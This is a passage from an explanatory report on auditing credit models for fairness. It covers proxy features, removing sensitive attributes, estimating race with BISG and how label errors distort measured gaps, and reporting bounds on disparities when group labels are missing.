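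This correction assumes that, within each ethnic group, the estimates are equally accurate for every value of the feature. That may be roughly true for years in the current job, but it fails for postcode, because the estimates already depend on where people live. Suppose half of the residents of South belong to the minority, but only 20% of the lender's applicants from South do. A method that relied on the address would still give a typical South applicant a probability of around 50% of belonging to the minority. If the lender then tested postcode against these labels, it would largely recover the census figures used to make them and learn little about its own applicants.

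Changing the screening measure does not help. For the same reason, a classifier would predict the estimated labels very well from postcode or from any column derived from an address, such as local house prices or distance to the nearest branch. To find out whether postcode is a proxy among its own applicants, the lender has to ask at least some of them for their ethnicity.

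## Is it enough to remove sensitive features and their proxies?

When an auditor flags a column such as postcode, the lender's easiest response is to delete it. In its basic form, fairness through unawareness leaves out only the columns that record a sensitive attribute. Lenders often drop proxy features as well, which *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) calls "suppression".

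### The case for removal

Removing sensitive features is simple and fits the rule against disparate treatment. A lender that never gives its model an applicant's race cannot openly set a higher cut-off for one race. A regulator can read the list of inputs to check that race is absent, without needing group labels or statistics. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) states that this approach, known as unawareness, reduces explicit bias but is generally insufficient.

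The rule also made sense when Congress wrote it. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* that loan officers in the 1970s used their own discretion to decide on applications, so forbidding them to consider race or sex was a natural way to protect borrowers. But even when a lender leaves race and sex out of a model's inputs, the model can often infer them from the other inputs.

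### Recovering a removed attribute

In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness setting* (2023), Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues removed sensitive columns from three public datasets and trained classifiers to predict the missing attribute from the remaining columns. They scored the classifiers by AUC, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. AUC can also be used to score a credit model, where it is the chance that a randomly chosen person who repaid has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. The ranges below cover three types of classifier.

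| Dataset | Columns removed | Attribute predicted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | Gender and marital status | Gender | 0.94 |
| Adult income | Gender, marital status, age, race and all columns correlated with them | Gender | 0.79–0.80 |
| Crime | Race | Race | 0.99 |
| German credit | Gender, age and race | Gender | 0.51–0.71 |

Only the second row reports a test of removing proxies. The researchers dropped every column whose correlation with a sensitive feature was above 0.35, which left education, occupation, type of employer, capital gains, capital losses and weekly hours. The classifiers still predicted gender correctly for about 75% of people, compared with 68% if they had labelled everyone male. The remaining columns included occupation and working hours, which Caton and Haas list as proxies for gender.

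The other rows are weaker evidence. The Crime dataset describes places rather than people, and the researchers removed no correlated columns from it. The German test set had only 100 people, and the classifier that scored 0.51 labelled all of them male.

Removing the correlated columns from the Adult data did not reliably make decisions fairer. Cornacchia and colleagues trained seven ordinary models to predict high incomes, with and without those columns. Removing the columns lowered accuracy in all seven models, by between 1 and 7 percentage points. The gap in true-positive rates between men and women narrowed in four models and widened in three.

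*Auditing fairness under unawareness through counterfactual reasoning* (Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues, 2023), a companion study, used the same six remaining columns. One of its most accurate models predicted a high income for women at 0.39 times the rate for men. The ratio in the recorded incomes was 0.36, so the model largely reproduced the existing gap even though gender was not among its inputs.

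This does not prove that the model was inferring gender. Men in the data earn more, so any accurate income model will favour them to some extent. The researchers' test has the same problem. They altered the features of people the model had rejected until it accepted them, then checked whether a gender classifier now put them in the other group. Women's profiles switched to "male" far more often than men's switched to "female", as one would expect whenever high earners are mostly men.

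Later work also finds that leaving out the sensitive attribute is not enough. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* tested two recent models that predict from example rows without being retrained for each task. Across 120 tasks built from US census data, they were the most accurate models on average but also among the least fair, even though they did not receive the sensitive attribute of the people they scored.

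### The cost of forcing the information out

If deleting columns leaves traces of group membership, a lender could train its model to erase them. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tried this on five tabular datasets. They measured how well a classifier could recover the group from a model's internal representation, the numbers the model computes between the inputs and the score. Then they altered the representation to make it as similar as possible in both groups. The table shows each figure before and after this change.

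| Dataset | AUC for recovering the group | AUC for predicting the outcome | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.93 → 0.58 | 0.89 → 0.79 | 0.28 → 0.40 |
| Dutch census | 0.77 → 0.52 | 0.90 → 0.71 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| Communities and crime | 0.79 → 0.55 | 0.85 → 0.67 | 0.20 → 0.28 |
| Taiwanese credit | 0.63 → 0.52 | 0.75 → 0.68 | 0.08 → 0.14 |
| COMPAS | 0.68 → 0.56 | 0.71 → 0.64 | 0.15 → 0.11 |

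The method nearly achieved demographic parity: the groups' rates of positive predictions differed by at most 5 points. But predictions got worse in all five datasets, and the gap in error rates widened in four of them. Both problems would probably be smaller for a typical lender, because the researchers had removed half of the positive outcomes from the group that already had fewer.

Some cost is unavoidable whenever outcomes differ between groups. If a model approves both groups at the same rate, then:

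error rate in group 1 + error rate in group 2 ≥ difference between the groups' outcome rates

In the lending example, 75% of majority applicants and 60% of minority applicants would repay. A lender with perfect foresight would approve 600 of the 800 majority applicants. To approve minority applicants at the same rate, it would have to approve 150 of 200, although only 120 would repay. The 30 errors amount to 15% of the minority group, which equals the difference between the two repayment rates.

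Parikh and colleagues got better results with a milder version, which aimed to make the representation similar across groups only among people with the same outcome. For example, minority applicants who would repay should look like majority applicants who would repay. The AUC for predicting outcomes fell by at most 0.03, and the equalized-odds gap narrowed in every dataset except Communities and Crime, where one of the groups being matched had fewer than 80 rows. The ordinary models therefore contained more group information than prediction required. However, calibration between groups worsened in most datasets.

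*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* reports a more favourable result for a similar idea. Its model learns to predict the outcome while making the sensitive attribute hard to recover. This improved the fairness measures by 32% to 75% compared with the strongest ordinary foundation model, and reduced accuracy by 2% to 11%. The two papers may not conflict, since Parikh and colleagues suspect that such methods help because they remove only part of the group information. A lender with no group labels could use neither method, because Parikh and colleagues' method needs them for training, and the foundation model, though trained on synthetic data, needs them for the example rows that the lender gives it.

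### An audit of about 80,000 loans

Removing a sensitive feature can create a disparity. Suppose 100 men and 100 women have identical values in every column a lender may use, but 80 of the men and 90 of the women would repay. A model without sex as an input will give all 200 a score of 0.85, which is too high for the men and too low for the women.

Coots and colleagues found this pattern at a US fintech platform that makes and prices personal loans automatically, without using race or sex. They examined 79,251 three-year loans from 2019. The platform had estimated borrowers' race with BISG and their sex from first names.

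They measured profit by the internal rate of return, the annual interest rate at which the repayments are worth as much as the money lent. For example, a $1,000 loan repaid with a single payment of $1,080 a year later has a return of 8%. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to each group should earn about the same return, and a group whose loans earn more is paying too much for its level of risk.

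Loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3% and 8.8%, but loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%. Loans to women earned 9.1%, against 8.3% for men. Black borrowers and men therefore got relatively good terms for their risk, and women got relatively bad ones.

The researchers considered two other explanations for the gaps. The first was that a cautious lender might accept lower returns on safer loans, but Black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups, and the platform was aiming for higher returns from them. The second was that Black borrowers and men might have been better at shopping around. To test this, the researchers used a second set of 125,345 applications to estimate returns if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first requested, and the gaps remained.

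The most likely cause was miscalibration. The platform withheld its own risk score, so the researchers trained a substitute on the same features. The substitute underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and overestimated how often women would. The platform's prices were consistent with the same errors, since among borrowers charged the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

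Adding the estimates of race and sex to the substitute model corrected the miscalibration. In a simulation, this changed who would get a loan and at what price:

| Group | Change in approval rate | Change in average interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| Other racial and ethnic groups | +1 point | Little change |
| Men | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Women | +1.5 points | Little change |

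The correction would therefore have helped women but made loans harder to get and more expensive for Black applicants. Someone who cares most about equal access to credit might prefer the uncorrected model. The AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, so a lender that checked only overall accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

The audit covers one lender and uses estimated group labels, which may understate racial gaps. It also tests prices rather than refusals. If a lender turned away minority applicants at random and priced the remaining loans fairly, the returns would look equal.

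### Testing the model without a feature

A lender can use drop-one testing to measure the effect of removing a feature before deciding whether to remove it. The lender trains the model with all its features, retrains it without that feature, and compares the accuracy and disparities of the two versions. If removing postcode barely reduces accuracy and narrows the approval gap, the lender has little reason to keep it.

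The result is harder to interpret in a complex model, because other columns can provide the same information as the missing one. Suppose the lender's table includes both postcode and distance to the nearest branch, and either is enough to tell North from South. Removing only one of them changes nothing, because the model can still use the other. The lender would clear both, although removing them together might change many decisions.

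Features that work only in combination cause the opposite problem. In the Ash and Birch example, a model needs both the broker and the product code to identify Muslim applicants. Removing either column would end any disparity based on that combination, so the test would attribute the whole effect to each. The result is still useful, because neither column looks like a proxy on its own.

The lender can deal with substitutes by removing related columns together, such as all those derived from an address. It should also retrain the model several times, because randomness in training can change some decisions even when the inputs stay the same.

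### Trimming or adjusting a feature

A lender can alter a feature instead of deleting it. Sharma suggests trimming length of credit history so that it reveals less about age. For example, the lender could record every history longer than ten years as ten. A 45-year-old and a 75-year-old might then have the same recorded value, but a one-year history would still suggest that an applicant was young.

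Sharma's feature adjuster is a more general version of this idea. It is a small model that adds a correction to each person's value:

adjusted value = original value + correction based on the person's other features

The adjuster is trained to make corrections that reduce the group's largest share in any region of the feature, which is the quantity Sharma's proxy test measures. A penalty discourages large corrections, and weakening the penalty hides more of the group information. The adjuster needs group labels only during training, not when the lender scores a new applicant.

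Sharma tried removing education from the Californian census data, in which low education was a proxy for "some other race". The model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and removing education lowered its AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. The table compares removing education with three strengths of adjustment by a neural network and with adding random noise.

| Version of the education column | Group's largest share in any region | Share of the AUC benefit kept |
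|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29% | 100% |
| Light adjustment | 24% | 89% |
| Medium adjustment | 16% | 77% |
| Strong adjustment | 14% | 51% |
| Random noise | 26% | 11% |
| Removed | 11% | 0% |

The adjustments did much better than noise, and all three brought the group's share below the 28% threshold that Sharma had chosen. But little was at stake, because education added only about 0.01 to the AUC in total. The earlier lender's 720 applicants who would repay and 280 who would not form 201,600 pairs, so an extra 0.01 means ranking about 2,000 more pairs correctly.

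A more basic weakness of the adjuster is that the lender's model receives the adjusted column together with the other features used to calculate the correction. A flexible enough model could learn the correction from those features and recover the original education level. The column passes the test, but the table as a whole contains as much information about the group as before. Sharma acknowledges that the method does not address complex proxies. Adjusted values would also be hard to explain to applicants, because two people with the same education could receive different values.

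### Out of the model but not out of the audit

The decision to give a model a sensitive feature is separate from the decision to use that feature in an audit. The fintech platform kept race and sex out of its model, and Coots and colleagues could find the mispricing only because they had estimates of both. A lender can do the same by storing group labels where its testers, but not its model, can use them. Deleting the labels would not change the model's decisions, but it would make any disparity much harder to find.

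The law is less clear about what a lender may do with the results. According to Coots and colleagues, adding race or sex to a US credit model would be unlawful, even to correct miscalibration. The EU's *Test-Achats* ruling similarly prevents insurers from setting premiums by sex.

Sharma notes that nobody has definitively established whether it is lawful to use group labels only in training. Keeping the labels out of the finished model may not settle the question, because Parikh and colleagues warn that a model trained to make groups look alike may have to treat similar people from different groups differently. In the EU, Article 4a of the AI Act allows organisations to process sensitive data to correct bias where strictly necessary, but this does not make every correction lawful under equality law.

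With its 2026 rule, the CFPB stopped recognising disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Before the rule, Coots and colleagues had argued that price gaps unrelated to risk could amount to disparate impact. Intentional proxies are still unlawful, but intent may be hard to judge, which adds another uncertainty for US lenders. If an audit shows that postcode closely tracks ethnicity and the lender keeps it because it predicts repayment, a court might have to decide whether knowing about the link is evidence of intent. A lender in that position should record why it kept the feature and which alternatives it tested.

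## How are missing group labels estimated, and how do the errors change the result?

BISG, the usual method for estimating race from surnames and addresses in the US, was introduced in health research in 2009. It gives each person a probability for each racial group rather than a single label, and auditors can calculate quite different disparities from the same probabilities.

### From a surname and an address to a probability

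BISG combines two sets of figures from the US Census Bureau. One lists 151,671 surnames, each held by at least 100 people, and the share of people with each surname who belong to each of six racial and ethnic groups. The other counts the residents of small areas by group. The formula is:

P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) ÷ sum of the same product over all six groups

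Here P(area | group) is the share of the group's whole US population that lives in the area. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) works through the example of someone called Smith who lives in California:

| Group | Share of Smiths | Share of the group living in California | Product | BISG probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73.35% | 7.91% | 5.80% | 72.00% |
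| Black | 22.22% | 6.03% | 1.34% | 16.61% |
| Hispanic | 1.56% | 27.76% | 0.43% | 5.37% |
| Multiracial | 1.63% | 17.52% | 0.29% | 3.54% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 33.35% | 0.13% | 1.65% |
| Native American | 0.85% | 7.86% | 0.07% | 0.83% |

The products add up to 8.06%, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Smith's probability of being Black falls from 22% to 17% because California has 12% of all US adults but only 6% of Black adults.

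In practice the CFPB used much smaller areas, usually census block groups. Suppose Smith lives in a block group with 800 Black and 200 white adults, which is about 0.0029% of the country's Black adults and 0.00013% of its white adults. The same calculation then gives an 87% probability that Smith is Black. This is higher than the block group's 80% because Black people make up 22% of Smiths but only 12% of the country's adults, so the surname is also evidence.

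A later version, BIFSG, adds first names by multiplying each product by P(first name | group). If Smith's first name were twice as common among Black people as among white people, the probability would rise from 87% to 93%.

The census surname list covers about 90% of the population, and the CFPB dropped anyone whose surname was not on it. In its own test, the CFPB lost 12% of applicants because of missing surnames and unusable addresses. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) tries to estimate race probabilities for surnames missing from the list.

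### Why relatives living nearby cause errors

BISG multiplies the evidence from the surname by the evidence from the address. This is correct only if, within each group, the surname reveals nothing about where someone lives:

P(area | group, surname) = P(area | group)

This rule fails for families because relatives share surnames and often live near each other. Suppose half of the Americans with a certain surname are Black and half are white. In a district of 900 white and 100 Black adults, the only people with that surname are 30 members of one Black family. BISG gives each of them a 39% probability of being Black, because the district has few Black residents. An auditor who assigned people to their most likely group would count all 30 as white.

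Broad categories cause a similar problem. Greengard and Gelman (2023), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, note that Korean surnames are common in Fort Lee, New Jersey, while Asian surnames across the river in Manhattan are much more likely to be Chinese. BISG puts both communities in one Asian group and assumes that they have the same distribution of surnames. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) adds that an Asian American called Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to have a high income and live in the eastern US. The surname can therefore be linked to the outcome of a loan application as well as to the address.

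Greengard and Gelman measured BISG's errors in Florida, where the voter register records self-reported race. They calculated BISG's inputs from the register itself, so that any remaining error came from the independence assumption. BISG undercounted Hispanic voters in 88% of counties, and by at least a quarter in nearly half of them. It undercounted Asian and Pacific Islander voters in 90% of counties.

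The proposed remedy is raking, which scales the estimates up or down until they match known totals. In a separate test with more realistic inputs, raking cut the average error in Florida from 10% to 4%. The totals came from voter lists and a national survey of voters. A lender would find raking harder because it does not know the racial make-up of its applicants.

### How accurate the probabilities are

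The CFPB tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applicants from 2011 and 2012 who had reported their race. It scored the probabilities by AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

| Group | Surname only | Area only | BISG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Black | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Hispanic | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| White | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Multiracial | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
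| Native American | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Combining the two sources helps most for Black and white people, who share many surnames. The method barely works for Native Americans. It assigned 238 of the 248 in the sample a probability below 10% of being Native American.

Group totals can be wrong even when the AUC is good. Adding up every applicant's probability of being Black gave an estimate of 14,262 Black applicants, 20% more than the 11,871 who had reported being Black. The CFPB says this is probably because the census describes all residents, whereas mortgage applicants are disproportionately white.

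### How US regulators have used BISG

In December 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department reached a $98 million settlement with Ally, a car-loan company, over discriminatory loan prices, with $80 million for borrowers. The agencies relied partly on BISG. Similar cases against Honda, Fifth Third Bank and Toyota followed in 2015 and 2016.

BISG could help the agencies estimate how many borrowers had overpaid, but not identify them. The consultancy Edgeworth Economics noted in *The Problems In CFPB Process For Identifying Race* (2016) that a probability cannot establish whether a particular Ms Smith is eligible for a payment. The CFPB explained in its 2014 paper how it calculated the probabilities but, according to *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025), did not disclose how it then estimated disparities.

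The car-loan cases were controversial. Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee (2015) published a report with "junk science" in its title. CFPB officials had acknowledged in internal documents that the method might overestimate disparities, according to F&I and Showroom's *CFPB Officials Acknowledge Issues With Proxy Methodology, American Banker Reports* (2015).

Federal agencies now have less reason to use BISG. Since the CFPB's 2026 rule, the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. But some state insurance regulators have proposed or allowed similar estimates. A draft Colorado rule from 2023 would require life insurers to estimate applicants' race with BIFSG and test for gaps in approvals and premiums every year. In 2024, New York's financial regulator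 told insurers that they could infer protected characteristics with "accepted statistical methodologies".

### Hard labels and weights

An auditor can use the probabilities in two ways. One is to put each person in a single group, which produces hard labels. Some auditors choose the likeliest group, while others require a probability of, say, 80% and leave out anyone who does not reach it for any group. The other way is to keep the probabilities and use them as weights:

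Weighted approval rate of a group = sum of approved applicants' probabilities of belonging to it ÷ sum of all applicants' probabilities of belonging to it

An approved applicant with a 70% probability of belonging to the minority adds 0.7 of an approval to the minority's total and 0.3 to the majority's.

The CFPB used the probabilities directly and warned against using thresholds to assign labels. In its mortgage sample, an 80% threshold would have labelled 8,314 applicants as Hispanic, 1,084 of them wrongly, although 11,073 had reported being Hispanic. The threshold would have missed a larger share of Black applicants, since only 39% of them had a probability of at least 80% of being Black.

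A study for a lenders' trade group found even worse results. According to F&I and Showroom, it reported that BISG with an 80% threshold correctly identified African Americans less than 25% of the time. This presumably means that BISG missed more than three-quarters of them, not that more than three-quarters of its labels were wrong, because 89% of the applicants above the threshold in the CFPB's sample were Black. The study also found that BISG inflated the gap in interest paid by African Americans by 87%.

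### The same number of errors can shrink or inflate a gap

The lender in the earlier example has 800 majority and 200 minority applicants, and approves 60% and 40% of them respectively. If a method mislabels 40 people in each group, 40 majority applicants count as minority and 40 minority applicants count as majority. The method labels 92% of applicants correctly, and the groups still appear to have 800 and 200 members, so the errors are not visible in the totals.

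If the errors are random, the mislabelled people have the same approval rates as the rest of their true groups, so the lender approves 24 of the 40 mislabelled majority applicants and 16 of the 40 mislabelled minority applicants.

Now suppose the method relies heavily on addresses. The mislabelled majority applicants live in a poor, mostly minority area, and the lender approves 20% of them (8 people). The mislabelled minority applicants live in a rich, mostly majority area, and the lender approves 70% of them (28 people).

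| | True labels | Random errors | Errors linked to address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved among 800 labelled majority | 480 (60%) | 472 (59%) | 500 (62.5%) |
| Approved among 200 labelled minority | 80 (40%) | 88 (44%) | 60 (30%) |
| Gap | 20 points | 15 points | 32.5 points |
| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.48 |

Random errors always shrink the gap, provided that more than half of the labels in each group are right:

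Measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of majority labels that are wrong − share of minority labels that are wrong)

In the example this is 20 × (1 − 0.05 − 0.20) = 15. Most of the shrinkage comes from the minority group, because 40 errors are a much larger share of a small group.

The errors linked to address have the opposite effect because they sort people partly by wealth. They label poorer majority applicants, whom the lender usually refuses, as minority and richer minority applicants as majority. An auditor who knows only that the labels are 92% accurate cannot tell which of these situations applies.

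### When each method overstates or understates a gap

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out the conditions mathematically. Hard labels will overstate a gap in approval rates, given enough data, if all four of these statements hold and at least one involves a real difference:

1. Among people labelled majority, minority members have an approval rate at least as high as majority members.
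2. Among people labelled minority, majority members have an approval rate no higher than minority members.
3. Majority members with the correct label have an approval rate at least as high as other majority members.
4. Minority members with the correct label have an approval rate no higher than other minority members.

If all four comparisons are reversed, hard labels understate the gap. If only some are, the result depends on the size of each difference and the number of people involved.

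Weighting has only one source of error if the probabilities themselves are correct. Write A for the true group, Y for approval and Z for the information behind the estimate, such as surname and address. With enough data, the error in the approval rate of group a is:

Weighted rate − true rate = −E[Cov(1(A = a), Y | Z)] ÷ P(A = a)

1(A = a) equals 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. The covariance is positive if members have a higher approval rate than non-members with the same Z, and E averages it over all values of Z. The error in the gap is the majority's error minus the minority's.

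Suppose Z is just the neighbourhood. Weighting understates the gap if the lender approves majority applicants more often than their minority neighbours, and overstates it if the lender approves the minority applicants more often. If the two groups have equal approval rates within each neighbourhood, weighting gives the correct gap, even when approval rates differ greatly between neighbourhoods.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with two neighbourhoods of 100 people. The rich one has 70 majority and 30 minority residents, and the poor one has 30 majority and 70 minority residents. With hard labels, everyone in the rich neighbourhood is counted as majority and everyone in the poor one as minority. The first two rows below use their lending policies. The third row takes the second and reverses the difference between majority and minority residents of the same neighbourhood.

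| Approval rates | True gap | Gap with hard labels | Gap with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich area 100%, poor area 0% | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Rich area: majority 70%, minority 80%. Poor area: majority 20%, minority 30% | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Rich area: majority 80%, minority 70%. Poor area: majority 30%, minority 20% | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

The third row resembles their result on real data. They used about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 with self-reported race, and estimated race from the census tract alone because the public records omit names. Hard labels overstated the approval gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. Weighting understated them because most people lived in tracts where white applicants had higher approval rates than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

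Of the four conditions for hard labels, only the last held fully in the mortgage data. Black and Hispanic applicants in tracts dominated by their own group had lower approval rates than those in more mixed tracts. This difference alone outweighed the other differences.

Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased both the overstatement and the share of applicants without a label, which rose from 6.5% to 63%. A low threshold gave a more accurate estimate only because two opposite errors happened to cancel, so Chen and colleagues do not recommend it as a general rule. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, hard labels overstated or understated the gap, depending on the threshold, and weighting understated it only slightly.

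Weighting seems the better default, because the auditor faces only one kind of error and may know its likely direction. If the auditor has good reason to think that a lender favours majority applicants over otherwise similar neighbours, the weighted gap is probably too small. But the auditor needs outside evidence of this, because the estimated labels do not provide it. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, show that such data generally cannot determine a disparity exactly, though an auditor can calculate bounds on it.

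### A test on 1.85 million voters

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested hard labels on car insurance premiums in North Carolina. They used the names, postcodes (ZIP codes) and self-reported race of 1,851,858 registered voters with driving licences in 100 ZIP codes. They then estimated each person's race with BIFSG and assigned the likeliest group. This table summarises the result:

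| Group | People who reported it | People labelled with it | Correct labels | Share of labels that are correct | Share of the group found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,238,168 | 1,307,952 | 1,126,267 | 86% | 91% |
| Black | 433,825 | 379,681 | 280,480 | 74% | 65% |
| Hispanic | 93,774 | 100,668 | 74,506 | 74% | 79% |
| Asian | 31,452 | 26,848 | 17,907 | 67% | 57% |
| Other | 54,639 | 36,709 | 7,327 | 20% | 13% |

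Xin and colleagues report an accuracy of 73.9% for Black voters, which is the share of people labelled Black who are Black. The method correctly labelled only about 65% of Black voters and labelled nearly a third (140,072) as white. It also labelled 82,036 white voters as Black. There were 1.7 times as many Black voters labelled white as white voters labelled Black, although the paper describes the two errors as comparatively balanced.

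The researchers did not have the voters' actual insurance prices. They gave each voter the average monthly premium for their ZIP code, age group and sex, as quoted by a comparison website. The quotes were for a standard driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord. They then compared each group's average with that of white voters, using three methods:

| Group | Gap with reported race | Gap with label mixing alone | Gap with estimated race |
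|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Other | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

The middle column isolates the effect of mixing people from different groups under one label. The researchers replaced every voter's premium with the average for their reported race, then compared the estimated groups. People labelled Black averaged $2.08 above the true white average, less than the true gap of $2.66, because many of them were white. People labelled white averaged $0.37 above the true white average because many of them were Black. The estimated gap is therefore $1.71, about a third less than the true one.

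With the voters' assigned premiums, however, the estimated gap for Black voters was $3.42, or 29% too large. The more a ZIP code's share of Black voters exceeded the state average, the more the method tended to overcount them, and premiums in those ZIP codes were also higher than race alone would predict. The labels therefore captured differences between neighbourhoods as well as between racial groups, as in the lender's second set of errors.

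Adjusting for age and sex, and for income, poverty and unemployment in each ZIP code, did not remove the distortion for Black voters. Their adjusted gap was $1.74 with reported race and $2.27 with estimated race. For Asian and Hispanic voters, the two methods gave similar results after the adjustment.

The study is good evidence that a regression with hard labels can mislead, which matters for tests like the one in Colorado's draft rule. But its design probably makes the problem look worse than it would be with individual prices. In its data, people of the same age group and sex in the same ZIP code always have the same premium, so the outcome depends heavily on the same information as the label. It also means that neighbours of different races have nearly equal premiums, which is close to the condition under which weighting works well. The study did not test weighting, which might have come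 much closer to $2.66.

### Objections to guessing people's race

Some critics object to estimating race even if the statistics are sound. People report their own race in these datasets, whereas BISG assigns it without asking them. With an 80% threshold, BISG would have labelled 881 white applicants in the CFPB's sample as Hispanic. A lender that stores such labels creates sensitive records, some of them false, about people who never agreed to them. Weighting avoids assigning anyone to a single group, but the lender still has to calculate and hold a probability for each applicant.

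The available categories are another difficulty. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) cites researchers who argue that BISG's categories don't single out groups that experience distinct disparities. For example, a lender could treat Vietnamese applicants badly and Indian applicants well, and the average for the Asian group might still look normal.

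Errors can also hide the people an audit is meant to protect. If a lender discriminates against Black applicants in mostly white suburbs, a method that labels them white will count their refusals as white refusals. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Ethics and Empathy in Using Imputation to Disaggregate Data for Racial Equity* (2021) warns that estimating race can do at least as much harm as leaving it out, particularly if nobody checks the data and methods for racial bias.

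The same report acknowledges that failing to break data down by race can also do considerable harm. This is the main argument of those who defend estimated labels, since without them there is often no measurement at all. The NewsLink Group (2021), a publisher of bankers' magazines, published an article saying there was "practically no other choice" for loans where lenders are not allowed to collect race. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* also concludes that estimated labels remain valuable despite their errors. In the lending example, even the inflated estimate of 32.5 points is more informative than the wide range of gaps possible without labels, although presenting it as exact could lead to an unfair accusation.

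The argument is weaker for a lender than for a regulator. Lenders are allowed to ask about race to test their own compliance, so a lender that relies only on BISG has usually chosen not to ask. A regulator or researcher who examines old decisions can rarely ask.

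## What can an auditor do without reliable group labels?

Suppose a regulator examining a lender's past decisions knows where the applicants lived and whom the lender approved, but nobody recorded their ethnicity and it is too late to ask. The regulator could use BISG to produce a single estimate of the gap in approval rates between ethnic groups, but that estimate could be badly wrong. A more cautious option is to report every gap consistent with the data.

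### The range of possible gaps

Take a district with 100 applicants, 90 of them from the minority, where the lender approved 30 people. At most ten of the approvals can have gone to majority applicants, so between 20 and 30 went to minority applicants. The minority's approval rate is therefore between 22% (20 of 90) and 33% (30 of 90). In general:

Fewest approved members of a group = approvals + members − applicants, or 0 if this is negative

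Most approved members of a group = approvals or members, whichever is smaller

These limits, or bounds, are much wider in a mixed district. If only 50 of the 100 applicants belonged to the minority, between 0 and 30 of them could have been approved, an approval rate of 0% to 60%.

The auditor adds up the limits for all the districts to cover a whole loan book. Suppose our lender approved 420 of its 680 applicants in North and 140 of its 320 in South. The last row of the table shows the same 1,000 applicants in a hypothetical, more segregated city. One area has 790 majority and 10 minority applicants, with 476 approvals, and the other has 10 majority and 190 minority applicants, with 84 approvals.

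| What the auditor knows | Minority's approval rate | Gap against the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Totals for the whole loan book | 0% to 100% | −55 to 70 points |
| Group sizes and approvals in North and South | 0% to 90% | −42.5 to 70 points |
| The same for the segregated city | 37% to 47% | 11 to 24 points |

The auditor can report that the minority fared worse in the segregated city without assuming anything about how the lender treats neighbours of different ethnicities, but cannot tell which group fared worse in North and South.

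Kallus and colleagues prove that nobody can narrow such a range without more data or an extra assumption. The range shrinks to a single value only if, in every district, either all applicants belong to one group or all received the same decision. Information that predicts the decision therefore helps as much as information that predicts ethnicity.

One test of the method used 14,903 US mortgage applications from people with incomes of up to $100,000, and predicted race from county, income or both. Every range contained the true gap, but all were fairly wide and none ruled out a gap of zero. More applications would hardly have narrowed them, because sampling error was already small. With the extra assumption that the link between race and approval changes only gradually with income, the range based on income showed that white applicants' approval rate was higher than Black applicants' or about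 the same. In a second test, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data predicted race well enough to give narrow ranges, but lenders have no data that predicts race comparably well.

Bounds have been used in practice, in a study by Elzayn and colleagues of disparities in tax-audit rates that Xin and colleagues mention. The weakness of bounds is that they treat far-fetched possibilities the same as plausible ones. The 70-point gap in North and South could occur only if the lender had refused every minority applicant. A lender could easily use such a wide range as an excuse to do nothing. But a single estimate from the same data would hide the uncertainty if published alone, so it is better to publish both.

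### Combining the lender's data with public statistics

The auditor can use other columns in place of the district. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) considers a bank that knows its applicants' savings and occupations, while a public table gives the ethnic make-up of each occupation. The auditor finds every combined table of savings, occupation and ethnicity that agrees with both sources, applies the bank's model to each, and records the smallest and largest gap between ethnic groups.

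The researchers simulated 25,000 cases, each with three yes/no columns. The range always contained the true gap, but it was 57 points wide on average. They also estimated the gap by averaging the gaps from all the possible combined tables. The mean error of this estimate was only 0.2 points, and they call it reasonably accurate. That description is too generous, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the mean. An auditor has only one case, and the errors across cases had a standard deviation of 15 points.

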